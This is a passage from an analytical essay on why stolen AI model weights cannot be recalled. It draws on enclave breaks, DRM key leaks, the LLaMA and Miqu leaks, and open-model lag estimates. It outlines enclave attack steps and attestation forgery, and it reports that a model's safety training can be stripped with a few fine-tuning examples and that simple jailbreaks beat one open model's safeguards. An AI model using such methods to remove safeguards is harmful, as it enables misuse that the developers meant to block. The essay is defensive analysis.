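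If the attacker copied the key itself, a fresh challenge does not help, because the attacker can sign the new challenge too. Garratt shows that the parties can still recover if they mix a secret from earlier conversations into their new keys and the attacker missed at least one of those conversations. Intel's recovery also relies on a secret the attacker lacks, the fused root key.

Intel's scheme provides less protection for data stored before an update. An updated chip can still open that data, so an attacker who takes over an enclave on the chip may be able to open it as well.

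In *How fast do you heal?*, Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues classify messaging protocols by how quickly they recover from a compromise, measured by how many messages an attacker can exploit before the channel is secure again. Faster recovery protects more messages. But a thief who has a complete copy of a model has nothing more to take from it, so faster recovery helps only if it comes before the copy is complete.

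### Which secrets an owner can replace

A recovery can rescue a secret only if the owner can replace it and the old copy then has no value.

| Secret | Can the owner replace it? | Is an old copy still useful afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | Yes, routinely | Only for reading recorded traffic from that session |
| Attestation key | Yes, through TCB recovery | No, once verifiers refuse the old version |
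| Password | Yes, in a minute | No, unless the user has the same password elsewhere |
| Fingerprint | No | Yes, wherever a system accepts it |
| Stored messages | No | Yes, for as long as the contents are sensitive |
| Model weights | Only by training a different model | Yes, the copy still runs |

Stolen passwords and attestation keys are easy to make useless because they work only if somebody else accepts them. The website can reject the password, and the key broker can reject attestations signed with the key. A stolen fingerprint can also be rejected, but its owner cannot replace it, so rejecting it is the only defence.

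A thief can use stolen messages and weights without anyone else accepting them, by reading the messages or running the model on a private machine that never contacts the owner. Session keys are an intermediate case because the owner can stop using one at any time, but the key still decrypts whatever the thief recorded while it was in use.

If an attacker might gain access to a device, the IETF recommends deleting both the readable and the encrypted copies of messages as soon as practical. A model developer cannot do the same with the model's weights while the model is in service.

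### Secret Network

The blockchain Secret Network has been through a recovery of this kind. It runs contracts on private data, and every participating computer, or node, holds the same master secret, called the consensus seed, in an SGX enclave. Users send encrypted transactions, the enclaves decrypt and process them, and the encrypted messages stay on the public chain. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the seed in 2022 and could have used it to read every private transaction since the chain began. They could not have used it to steal funds directly, because it protects only privacy.

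In sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website that accompanies the paper, the researchers divide the attack into two phases:

1. **Prepare.** The attacker buys an inexpensive PC with a vulnerable processor and follows the ordinary instructions for joining the network. The new node receives a copy of the seed, which the processor encrypts and stores on the PC. This takes no special skill.

2. **Exploit.** The attacker uses the processor flaw to extract the seed from the stored copy. This takes expertise, but no contact with the network.

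The flaw became public on 9 August 2022, and the network closed the first phase of the attack on 4 October by blocking new registrations. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine in the meantime could still carry out the second phase years later. The fix would not stop them, because they owned the PC and could choose not to install it.

The developers then ejected the vulnerable nodes and started work on seed rotation. Secret Network (2022) told its users that with rotation, any compromise would be "limited to only historical data". A new seed protects new transactions but not old ones, because anyone may have a copy of the chain in which the old seed still decrypts them. The network can re-encrypt its own records but not other people's copies.

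The developers and the researchers disagreed about whether anyone had stolen the seed. Secret Network said it was confident that no data had leaked, because only about twenty vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public. Some of these belonged to the researchers, and it could link nearly all the others to known participants. The researchers replied that an attacker could have used a healthy node to prepare a copy of the seed for a vulnerable machine without registering that machine on the chain. Secret Network considered this theoretically possible but implausible. Nobody has produced evidence of a theft, but the registration records are weak evidence that none occurred, since a careful thief would not appear in them.

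Secret Network later showed how to deal with that uncertainty when the secret is replaceable. After researchers published WireTap, one of the interposer attacks that preceded TEE.fail, Secret Network announced that it had changed the seed in case somebody else had found the technique first, though it had no sign that anyone had. It had also stopped accepting new nodes and drawn up a list of trusted ones. Replacing the seed on suspicion alone took little work, whereas a model developer with the same suspicion would have to train a different model.

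### The NEAR AI intrusion

On 8 November 2026, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that runs open models inside enclaves and sells private access to them. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served the models, to run code on one inference server, and from there got into other parts of the company's systems.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) appeared the next day. The company had ended all active sessions, replaced its credentials and its agents' access tokens, revoked two customers' keys that had appeared in logs, and patched SGLang on every inference server. By ordinary standards, the recovery was fast and thorough.

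The recovery could not make the exposed data private again. The intruder had downloaded names, email addresses and some account balances belonging to about 100 users, along with chat history, settings, logs and other data from 18 customers' agents that NEAR AI still ran outside its enclaves. NEAR AI said the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them on 8 November, including those in confidential mode, but did not say that the intruder had read any.

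The enclave hardware worked as designed throughout. As NEAR AI acknowledged, confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host machine but does not protect against a flaw in the software inside. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw either, because it shows which program started, and the undiscovered bug was in the approved program.

NEAR AI's models are open, so the weights on its servers were not secret. The same flaw would have been far more serious with a closed model, because an intruder who can run code inside the serving program can probably copy the weights.

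### What the Weight Custody Manifest can withdraw

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw a model from a customer after delivery. According to an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique for the Agentic AI Foundation, the enclave must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the decryption key from its memory. A developer who falls out with the bank, or who learns of a break, can refuse the next renewal.

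This works as long as the customer's machine really is an enclave running the approved program. Even then, Siddique warns that software marking a key as wiped does not prove that the memory is empty. He adds that if the approved program contains a function for exporting the weights, an enclave will run it too.

The scheme fails against a thief who has extracted an attestation key because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature does not reveal the extraction. Each of the broker's challenges works only once, so a thief cannot reuse an old attestation. But a thief with the attestation key can answer a new challenge and receive the decryption key on their own machine. That machine does not run OPAQUE's program, so it will not wipe anything when the authorisation lapses.

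Withdrawal therefore helps enforce a contract with a customer who has stayed within the system, but it does not recall weights from someone who has taken them out. OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

### A copied file, a broken enclave and a patch

Suppose the bank from the earlier example stores a one-terabyte model encrypted with a 32-byte key, a common size for strong encryption. Encrypting the weights W with the key k produces the file C = E(k, W), and decrypting C recovers W = D(k, C). A theft could then go as follows.

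| Day | What happens | What the thief has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thief copies the encrypted file from the bank's storage | C, which is unreadable |
| 40 | The thief breaks the enclave and takes the decryption key | C and k, and therefore W |
| 90 | The manufacturer publishes a patch and the bank installs it. The broker refuses machines without it, and the developer encrypts the weights again with a new key | C and k, and therefore W |

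On day 90, the developer creates a new key k′ and a new file C′ = E(k′, W). The thief's disk still holds the old file C, and k still opens it. The patch changes the bank's processor, which the thief no longer needs.

A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the 32-byte key to read the whole terabyte. The key is much easier to steal than the file. At 100 megabits per second, the file takes about 22 hours to transfer, while the key fits in a single network packet and can be written down as 64 letters and digits. An alarm that looks for large transfers would probably miss the theft of the key on day 40, because the thief had already copied the file, still encrypted, from ordinary storage on day 0.

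If the patch had arrived on day 30, before the thief found a way in, the copied file would probably have stayed unreadable. The exception is a case like Secret Network's, where the thief's own machine had already received and stored the key. The thief could then leave that machine unpatched and break into it at any later date. An enclave that keeps the key only in working memory no longer poses this danger once it shuts down.

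Changing the key before the break helps too. If the developer had re-encrypted the weights under a new key on day 20 and destroyed every copy of k, nobody could have opened the file from day 0. Several enclave systems already support key rotation. *Dstack* (2025), a framework for running ordinary software packages in enclaves, gives applications a transition period to re-encrypt their data before it destroys the old root key. *RaceTEE* (2025), a design for private blockchain contracts, changes the key for a contract's data after a set number of runs.

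Key rotation gives weights only limited protection. The break on day 40 would still expose the new key, and the thief would then need only a fresh copy of the encrypted file. A complete break could also expose the readable weights in the enclave's memory, so the thief would need neither the file nor the key. Rotation helps most against an outsider who had access to the storage once and cannot get back in.

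The patch on day 90 is still worth installing, because it keeps other thieves out and protects the next model the developer sends to the bank. Nothing the developer can do after day 40 affects the thief's copy of the current model.

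## What content-protection keys do and do not show about weights

Film studios faced a similar problem long before AI developers. A disc holds an encrypted film, and the player, which the buyer owns, has to decrypt the film to show it. The comparison with model weights is useful, but it is easy to equate leaked weights with leaked keys, because the best-known leaks in disc protection were of keys. Leaked weights are more like a decrypted film. The studios could make many of the leaked keys useless on new discs, but they had no such remedy for a film that someone had already decrypted.

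### How AACS protects a disc

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and on HD DVD, a competing format that failed. The older system on DVDs gave every player of the same model the same decryption keys, according to Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005). Under AACS, each player can have its own set. The specification from AACS LA (2019), the body that licenses the system, describes how a player gets from those keys to the film:

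1. The manufacturer builds a set of secret device keys into the player. AACS LA supplies them, and each is 128 bits long.

2. The disc carries a media key block, a table that holds one secret, the media key, encrypted in several different ways. The player uses its device keys to calculate a processing key, which decrypts one entry in the table and yields the media key.

3. The player combines the media key with information about the disc to unlock the title key.

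4. The title key decrypts the film.

All valid players calculate the same media key, even if they have different device keys. AACS LA can therefore exclude one player without affecting the others. It arranges the players as the leaves of a very large tree of keys, and each player can calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its own leaf to the top. Suppose there are four players, A, B, C and D, and somebody publishes B's device keys. AACS LA then encrypts the media key with B's leaf key, which A, C and D can calculate but B cannot. Excluding many players scattered around the tree takes an average of about 1.28 entries in the block per excluded player.

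This revocation applies only to discs that carry the new block. A disc sold last year still has the old block, so B's keys still open it.

### The key releases of 2007

Around the start of 2007, hobbyists began searching the memory of their PCs while licensed player programs were running. They first found title keys, each of which decrypted one film. On 13 February, a processing key for the first version of the media key block was published, and it worked on every AACS disc released by then. The key is only 16 bytes long. AACS LA demanded that websites remove it, but Digg and Wikipedia eventually let their users publish it.

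In April, the AACS consortium revoked the device keys of two player programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Their makers issued new keys in software updates, which customers had to install to watch new films. The next block in use, version 3, arrived with the *Matrix* trilogy on 22 May, and the February key did not open it.

The new protection was broken before the release date. Somebody got past version 3 on 17 May, and its processing key appeared in a blog comment on 23 May. Later versions lasted from less than a day to about six months. Batori, in *Full AACSess*, a talk at a hacker congress, describes a cat-and-mouse game in which people kept extracting new keys from sources such as software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware.

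Revocation worked as intended, since each new block shut out the keys already public. But it could not stop anyone from extracting the next key, because the player programs still ran on attackers' own computers. The February key still opens discs made before the revocation, and will as long as those discs are readable.

### The HDCP master key

A licensing body can revoke only keys that it can list, so revocation fails against an attacker who can make new ones. This happened to High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts the video signal on the cable between a player and a screen. When devices A and B connect, they exchange public vectors, and each calculates the same secret:

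K = u_A · v_B = u_B · v_A

Here v_A is A's public vector, a list of twenty ones and twenty zeros in some order, and u_A is its private vector of forty 56-bit numbers. The licensing body calculates each private vector from the matching public one as u_A = S v_A, where S is a secret 40-by-40 matrix that serves as the master key.

In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that ordinary linear algebra is enough to recover the matrix S. An attacker needs the key pairs of forty devices whose public vectors are sufficiently independent, and a desktop computer can then calculate S in seconds. The attacker could extract the keys from forty devices or buy them, since a manufacturer's licence offered 10,000 pairs for $16,000. With S, the attacker can pick a new public vector and calculate the matching private one. No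 revocation list contains the new pair, because the licensing body never issued it.

Someone posted the matrix online in September 2010. Intel confirmed that the key was real; the licensing body was an Intel subsidiary, as Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* notes. The speakers in 38C3's *The master key* (2024) say that they derived the key from public sources and cheap hardware, much as Crosby and colleagues had predicted, although people usually call this a leak.

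Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains how the leak eliminated the system's security. With the master key, anyone who records the handshake between two devices can calculate their private keys and decrypt the signal, and anyone who builds unlicensed devices can give them valid keys. The industry responded with a different system, HDCP 2, which uses standard encryption and certificates with a revocation list, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012).

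The practical damage was probably modest. Princeton CITP expected the large manufacturers to keep buying licences, because HDCP had served less to secure films than to control which electronics came to market. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a forecast of black-market hardware rather than free software of the kind that had decrypted DVDs. Commercial and legal pressure can restrain companies that want to sell televisions, but it would do much less to restrain someone who stole a model and ran it in private.

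### PowerDVD and the film keys in Intel's enclave

AACS LA introduced a second version of its system, AACS2, for ultra-high-definition (UHD) Blu-ray, which launched in 2015. It had published the design of the original AACS, but it kept the AACS2 specification secret and required anyone who built a player to sign a strict non-disclosure agreement. On PCs, the keys and decryption code had to stay inside an SGX enclave. According to Genkin and Garman, CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play the discs on a computer.

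CyberLink's PowerDVD received its disc keys much as an enclave receives a weight-decryption key. An enclave on the customer's PC sent an attestation to a server, which sent back the AACS2 keys. Intel's attestation service reported when a PC lacked security updates, but CyberLink accepted such PCs anyway.

CyberLink had an understandable reason. The need for SGX already ruled out many computers, and the fixes came as BIOS updates, which ordinary film viewers could hardly be expected to install. The researchers behind sgx.fail showed what that tolerance cost:

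1. They took a PC with an Intel Core i7-6820HQ processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a well-known SGX flaw. PowerDVD still played UHD discs on it.

2. They used Foreshadow to extract the machine's attestation keys.

3. With those keys, they signed their own attestations. They could now run CyberLink's enclave program outside SGX, where they could watch it work and take it apart.

4. They ran the part of the program that requests the disc keys. The server could not tell their imitation from a real enclave, and it sent them the AACS2 keys.

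The researchers used a flaw that Intel had already supplied a fix for, and they did not have to break the encryption on the disc. Batori later gave the first public description of how AACS2 works and demonstrated a UHD disc playing on an unofficial platform. The enclave was useful in keeping the design out of public view for years, but it protected the keys only as well as the least secure machine that CyberLink accepted.

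After the disclosure, the researchers expected CyberLink to keep trusting outdated machines because its customers would still not update them. Intel had meanwhile removed the enclave feature from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation of Core chips. Intel confirms on a support page that UHD discs do not play on computers with those chips or later ones, so the licensed player works only on older PCs. A model developer who relies on one vendor's enclave similarly risks the vendor discontinuing it, though Intel is offering TDX as a successor on servers.

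### Weights correspond to the film

These cases suggest the following correspondence.

| Disc protection | Model in an enclave | What the owner can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Attestation key | Refuse the key from then on |
| Master key, as in HDCP | Vendor's root key | Replace the root of the system, since revoking single keys no longer helps |
| Title key | Weight-decryption key | Use a new key for new copies, while the old key still opens the old ones |
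| Film | Weights | Nothing that affects the thief's copy |

A key broker can refuse an extracted attestation key, just as AACS LA could refuse an extracted device key on every future title. The permanent loss of the 2007 disc keys therefore does not show that an extracted attestation key is lost for good. Leaked weights, like the film itself, do stay exposed for good, as does any key that opens discs already sold.

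An attestation key is easier to make harmless than a device key. An AACS player works offline, and the disc contains everything else a thief needs. An enclave must request the weight-decryption key from a key broker, which can start rejecting a stolen attestation key at any time, even for a model the developer has already delivered. This advantage ends once the broker releases the weight-decryption key, because a thief with that key and the encrypted file is in the same position as someone with a title key and a disc.

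HDCP's master key is a looser match for an enclave vendor's root key. The HDCP key generated every device's private keys, so its loss exposed all of them. The vendor's root key signs certificates for keys the chips already have. If it were stolen, the vendor could in principle create a new root and recertify the same chips, although every verifier would have to switch to it. Ermolov's wrapping key resembles the HDCP key in that many devices depend on it, though only within one chip family.

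### The case for renewable protection

The disc industry also produced an argument for accepting breaks and planning for them. In *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) observe that most commercial protection systems fail completely once someone breaks a single implementation. They considered breaks inevitable because a successful disc format lasts for many years and runs on many kinds of player, so they wanted a system that could survive them.

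Kocher and colleagues proposed to let studios detect and respond to piracy much as credit card companies handle fraud. The magnetic stripe is fundamentally insecure, yet card companies kept fraud below 0.1 percent of transaction volume by detecting it and responding. Each disc would carry its own security program, which would run on a simple virtual machine in the player, check the player for known weaknesses and determine whether and how to decrypt the disc. If pirates broke the protection on one title, the studio could put a better program on the next.

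To respond to a break, the studio also has to know which player the pirates used, so Kocher and colleagues added forensic marks. A disc might contain two slightly different versions of a small part of each of 500 video frames, and which version a player decrypts would depend on its identity. The studio can then work out the player's identity from a pirated copy. Pirates may try to obscure the marks by mixing the output of several players, but this fails if enough frames are marked. In one worked example with 1,620 marked frames, the studio can identify all four players the pirates used, out of a billion, with a probability above 99.9999999 percent.

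Independent Security Evaluators found AACS's simpler tracing method weak. It would probably identify a player only after pirates had used it on four to six titles, and they could buy a new one before then. They could also cut the marked segments, which made up perhaps 10 to 30 seconds of a film.

Independent Security Evaluators were more concerned about class breaks, in which one attack works on every player of the same model. Revoking individual players would not stop such an attack, because the attacker could buy another player of that model. Revoking the whole model would also disable honest owners' players and might cost more than the industry could bear. A security program on each new disc could instead repair or restrict the affected players without disabling them. TEE.fail creates a comparable problem for enclave users, since most owners of the affected processors are honest.

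Kocher and colleagues wrote that no technology can eliminate copying of content "that has had its protection removed", and they did not claim that renewal could retrieve it. They also wrote that older content was more likely to be pirated than newer titles, which benefited from newer defences. Their company had patents on the proposal and a business designing such systems, which is a reason for caution about its promised benefits, though not about these concessions.

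A model developer can use part of the scheme. The loading program already does the job of the disc's security program, and the developer can improve it with every release. But a renewal that protects the next title is useful only if the owner can tolerate losing the current one.

They also pointed out an incentive problem that applies to enclaves. DVD player manufacturers paid for security but bore no loss when their products failed, and some appear to have weakened their players on purpose to please customers. A chip maker likewise does not bear most of the loss if a customer's weights leak. A leak could hurt its reputation, but it can also declare an attack out of scope, as Intel and AMD did with TEE.fail.

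### The darknet paper

In 2002, four Microsoft researchers argued that copy protection for mass-market goods would ultimately fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copied files, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
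2. Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

One expert who decrypts a film can therefore supply it to everyone else, who need no skill. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that what an attacker learns from one player also lets them break the others. Even a system without that weakness leaks the film once an attacker breaks one player.

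How much this matters depends on how well the darknet spreads copies. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached every interested user instantly, but that even weak protection would be effective if users formed small, isolated groups. They thought that lawsuits could shut down central servers and search engines, but that sharing among friends would continue and become more efficient as storage got cheaper.

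The paper does not support the conclusion that all weights will eventually leak. Its first assumption concerns works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and Biddle and colleagues exclude military, industrial and personal secrets. A closed model in a few dozen data centres, whose operators have all signed contracts, is much closer to an industrial secret than to a film. The assumption would be more plausible for weights if developers shipped them in encrypted form to very many customers.

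A darknet also needs devices on which people can use what they copy. Almost everyone has a device that can play a film, but running a model with a trillion weights takes a server full of accelerators. Fewer people could therefore use a leaked frontier model, and fewer would have a reason to store and share a file of a terabyte or more. The argument about the importance of a single success does carry over to weights. Once one person gets the weights out in readable form, the protection is defeated for everyone they give a copy to, however secure the other enclaves remain.

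### Where films and weights differ

Some of the differences favour the model developer, who can insist on updates where CyberLink could not. In the disc cases, the attackers also had the players in their own homes, where they could experiment for months without anyone noticing. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often thieves will succeed against a server in a guarded building, but better evidence about a server whose owner is the suspected thief, like the bank in the earlier example.

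The other differences make a leak of weights more serious. Studios release new films regularly and can tolerate a lot of copying. Kocher and colleagues thought studios could tolerate piracy rates considerably higher than those of card fraud, because piracy meant "lost opportunity instead of lost money". Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, and suggested that many would earn more by selling unprotected files. A frontier developer has only a few models at a time, and one theft can take the most valuable of them. Cheaper access to the official model might win back some customers, but it would not deter a thief who wants to use the model in ways the developer forbids.

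Independent Security Evaluators judged that piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release. Delaying pirates by a month can therefore save much of the film's value, so they considered protection worthwhile even though they expected each title to be pirated eventually. Weights lose value on a different schedule, so a few weeks' delay may save much less of it.

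Also, people can only watch a copied film, which loses the studio some sales. But a copied model can do new work for as long as it runs, and the thief can train it further or remove its safeguards. The harm depends on how the thief uses the model, so nobody can estimate that harm from the model's price.

Finally, the studios' opponents were hobbyists and commercial pirates, who usually gave themselves away because hobbyists published the keys and pirates had to offer their copies to customers. AACS LA could revoke a key only after learning that it was in use. Kocher and colleagues relied on the police to deal with the most determined pirates. A state that steals weights is beyond the reach of the police and doesn't need to publish or sell anything. If it runs the model in secret, the developer has no pirated copy to examine and may never learn that there is a break to repair.

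## How permanent a weight leak is, and how long its harm lasts

A leak can be permanent without doing harm for long. The thief's copy will still run in ten years, but by then anyone may be able to download a better model for free. Premise 3 (a developer cannot replace or recall leaked weights) and premise 4 (the harm of a leak lasts long enough to matter) therefore need separate evidence, and the evidence for premise 3 is much stronger.

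### Why a developer cannot rotate weights

A developer can refuse a stolen key, but a thief can use stolen weights without presenting them to anyone. Changing the developer's own copy therefore doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen one.

A developer can even change nearly every number in the file and still have the same model. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a November paper on protecting models in devices such as drones and heart monitors, show how this works for a small piece of a neural network:

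h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c

Here x is the input, W and V are tables of weights, b and c are numbers to add, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The developer can reorder the intermediate values h with a permutation P, multiply them by positive factors D, and undo both changes in the next layer:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

If W = 2, V = 5 and x = 3 are single numbers and nothing is added, the output is 5 × (2 × 3) = 30. If the developer multiplies W by ten and divides V by ten, the output is 0.5 × (20 × 3), which is still 30.

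Oesch and colleagues suggest having a device keep rearranging its weights to hinder attackers who measure a chip's power use, because those attackers have to average many runs of the same computation. Rearranging the weights does nothing about a theft that has already happened, because the old numbers still produce 30.

Retraining changes the model's answers only in the developer's own copy. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI built its latest model by training an earlier one, Kimi K3, much further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, and everyone who downloaded them can still run the older model. Oesch and colleagues make the same point about stolen copies, writing that revocation can stop future updates and keys but "cannot recall weights already extracted". They were writing about small models on small devices, but the point applies to models of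 any size.

Some designers try to tie a model to its hardware in advance, so that a copy gives wrong answers without a secret key stored in the device. Oesch and colleagues describe one such scheme, HPNN, and a later attack on it. The attackers recovered information about the key from the locked model's architecture, weights and output scores, without reading the key directly.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

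In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta got the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights, but by then many people had copies. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

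In the second leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark. He suggested that the poster might credit Mistral, but he did not demand that the copy be removed.

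The Miqu leak is the closer parallel to a leak from a bank that runs a model on its own premises, because the leaker worked for an organisation that Mistral had trusted with the files. A watermark can prove ownership, and one unique to each customer can show who leaked the copy. But Oesch and colleagues point out that a watermark cannot stop anyone from using a stolen model in private.

These leaks support premise 3 but count somewhat against premise 4. Copies of LLaMA still work, but hardly anyone has a reason to misuse a model from 2023 when far better ones are free. The leaks are also weak evidence of how often thieves succeed against enclaves, because neither developer had kept the files in one. Public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model in 2025 or 2026, and an intelligence agency that had done so would have no reason to announce it.

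Takedowns would probably be even less effective today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish altered versions of existing ones. After a leak, a developer would have to find every altered version as well as the original. A website could automatically block files with the same hash as the leaked one, but reordering the weights, as in the equations above, changes the hash without damaging the model.

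The police might still catch a thief and seize the disk before the copy spreads. Even in that best case for recall, the developer could not be sure that there was no second disk.

### Removing the safeguards from a stolen copy

When a company hosts its own model, much of the protection against misuse is outside the weights. The company can filter requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. None of these protections apply to a copy run by a thief. Companies that deliberately publish their weights also give up much of this control. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), once such files are widespread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

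Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps that training, but a thief can undo it cheaply. Gomes cites 2024 work in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen examples and minutes of work were enough, and that techniques for making models resist this tampering were still inadequate.

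Gomes takes this as an argument against restricting open models. Qi and colleagues also succeeded against a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, so keeping weights secret does not remove the weakness. But OpenAI can screen the examples that customers submit and withdraw an altered model afterwards, and it could do neither with a copy on a thief's machine.

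A thief may not need to retrain the model. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Their comparison may not apply to a stolen Claude, because a thief would not have to defeat any safeguards that run on Anthropic's servers.

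### The objection that weights lose their value

Suppose a developer's best model leaks today, and four months from now another company publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can then use the published one, so the leak only makes that misuse possible four months sooner.

This can be written as a simple model. Let g be the number of months until an equally capable open model appears, and h the harm per month from having the leaked model widely available. Then

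added harm ≈ h × g

The value of g depends on how old the model is when it leaks. If open models match a closed model L months after its release, and the leak happens s months after release, then

g = L − s, or zero if s is greater than L

If the lag L is four months, a leak on the day of release gives g = 4 and added harm of 4h. If h were $100 million a month, a figure invented for illustration, that harm would be $400 million. If the same model leaks six months after release, an equally capable open model has already been available for two months, so g is zero and the leak adds no harm.

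If these numbers are right, a developer needs to guard each new model closely for only about four months. That would greatly weaken the case for extreme protection, so the actual length of the lag matters.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match closed ones on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Other well-known open models took longer: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

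Raschka also gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro as of 3 December. This is the age of the closed model's score on that date, so it includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights came out. If Claude Fable 5.1 had leaked on its release day, g would have been 64 days.

For other models, g may be longer than these lags suggest. Raschka starts from each open model and looks back to the first closed model that equalled or beat it. A closed model that scored slightly higher than that open model isn't matched until a later open release. Claude Fable 5.2's g is still unknown because it scored 368 on 3 December, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model.

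The average lag is somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open models have been an average of four months behind on its capabilities index since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task each model can complete.

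Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The difference may arise because developers tune their models to public tests, knowingly or not. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial that also suggests a wider gap, in which Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff normally do. Open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, on which the leading closed models did best.

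The lag also varies by skill. Barry puts it at six to seven months for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

| Measure | Lag (L) | g if the model leaks at release | g if it leaks six months later |
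|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Fable 5.1 (Raschka) | 64 days | about 2 months | 0 |
| General capability, average (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 4 months | 0 |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 0–1 month |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 8–10 months | 2–4 months |

The right row depends on the harm. For cyberattacks, a developer should use the hacking figure, under which a new model needs close protection for about half a year. That period starts before release, since a thief can steal a model during testing. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a thief takes a model two months before release, s is −2 and g is two months longer than the lag.

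### Harm that outlasts the lag

A few months can matter a good deal, as the release of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and described it as the first that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

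Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 to be such a model, so by their account the head start lasted about five months. It may have lasted longer, since GLM-5.3 still scores only 160 on Epoch AI's index, while Mythos Preview scores 165. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers could have begun looking for the same flaws when defenders did. A leak does more harm in a month when nobody has fixed the flaws yet than in one when defenders have already fixed many of them, but the simple model treats every month as equally harmful.

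*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an example of what an attacker can do with such a model. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before it reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to the flaws behind them and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. An attacker could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page.

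Harm of this kind continues after g ends. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network in the second month after a leak may still be inside in the tenth, and the patients' records will never be private again. In the simple model, h must therefore include all the later consequences of attacks that begin during g. If h is large enough, even a g of two months is too long. This would be true of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, even if an open model were about to offer the same help.

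### Capabilities that open developers withhold

The objection also assumes that open models will eventually match every skill of the closed ones, but their developers could choose to leave some out. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot says it removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it does not want to release open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If every open developer did this successfully, L would never end for hacking, and a leaked closed model could remain uniquely dangerous for years.

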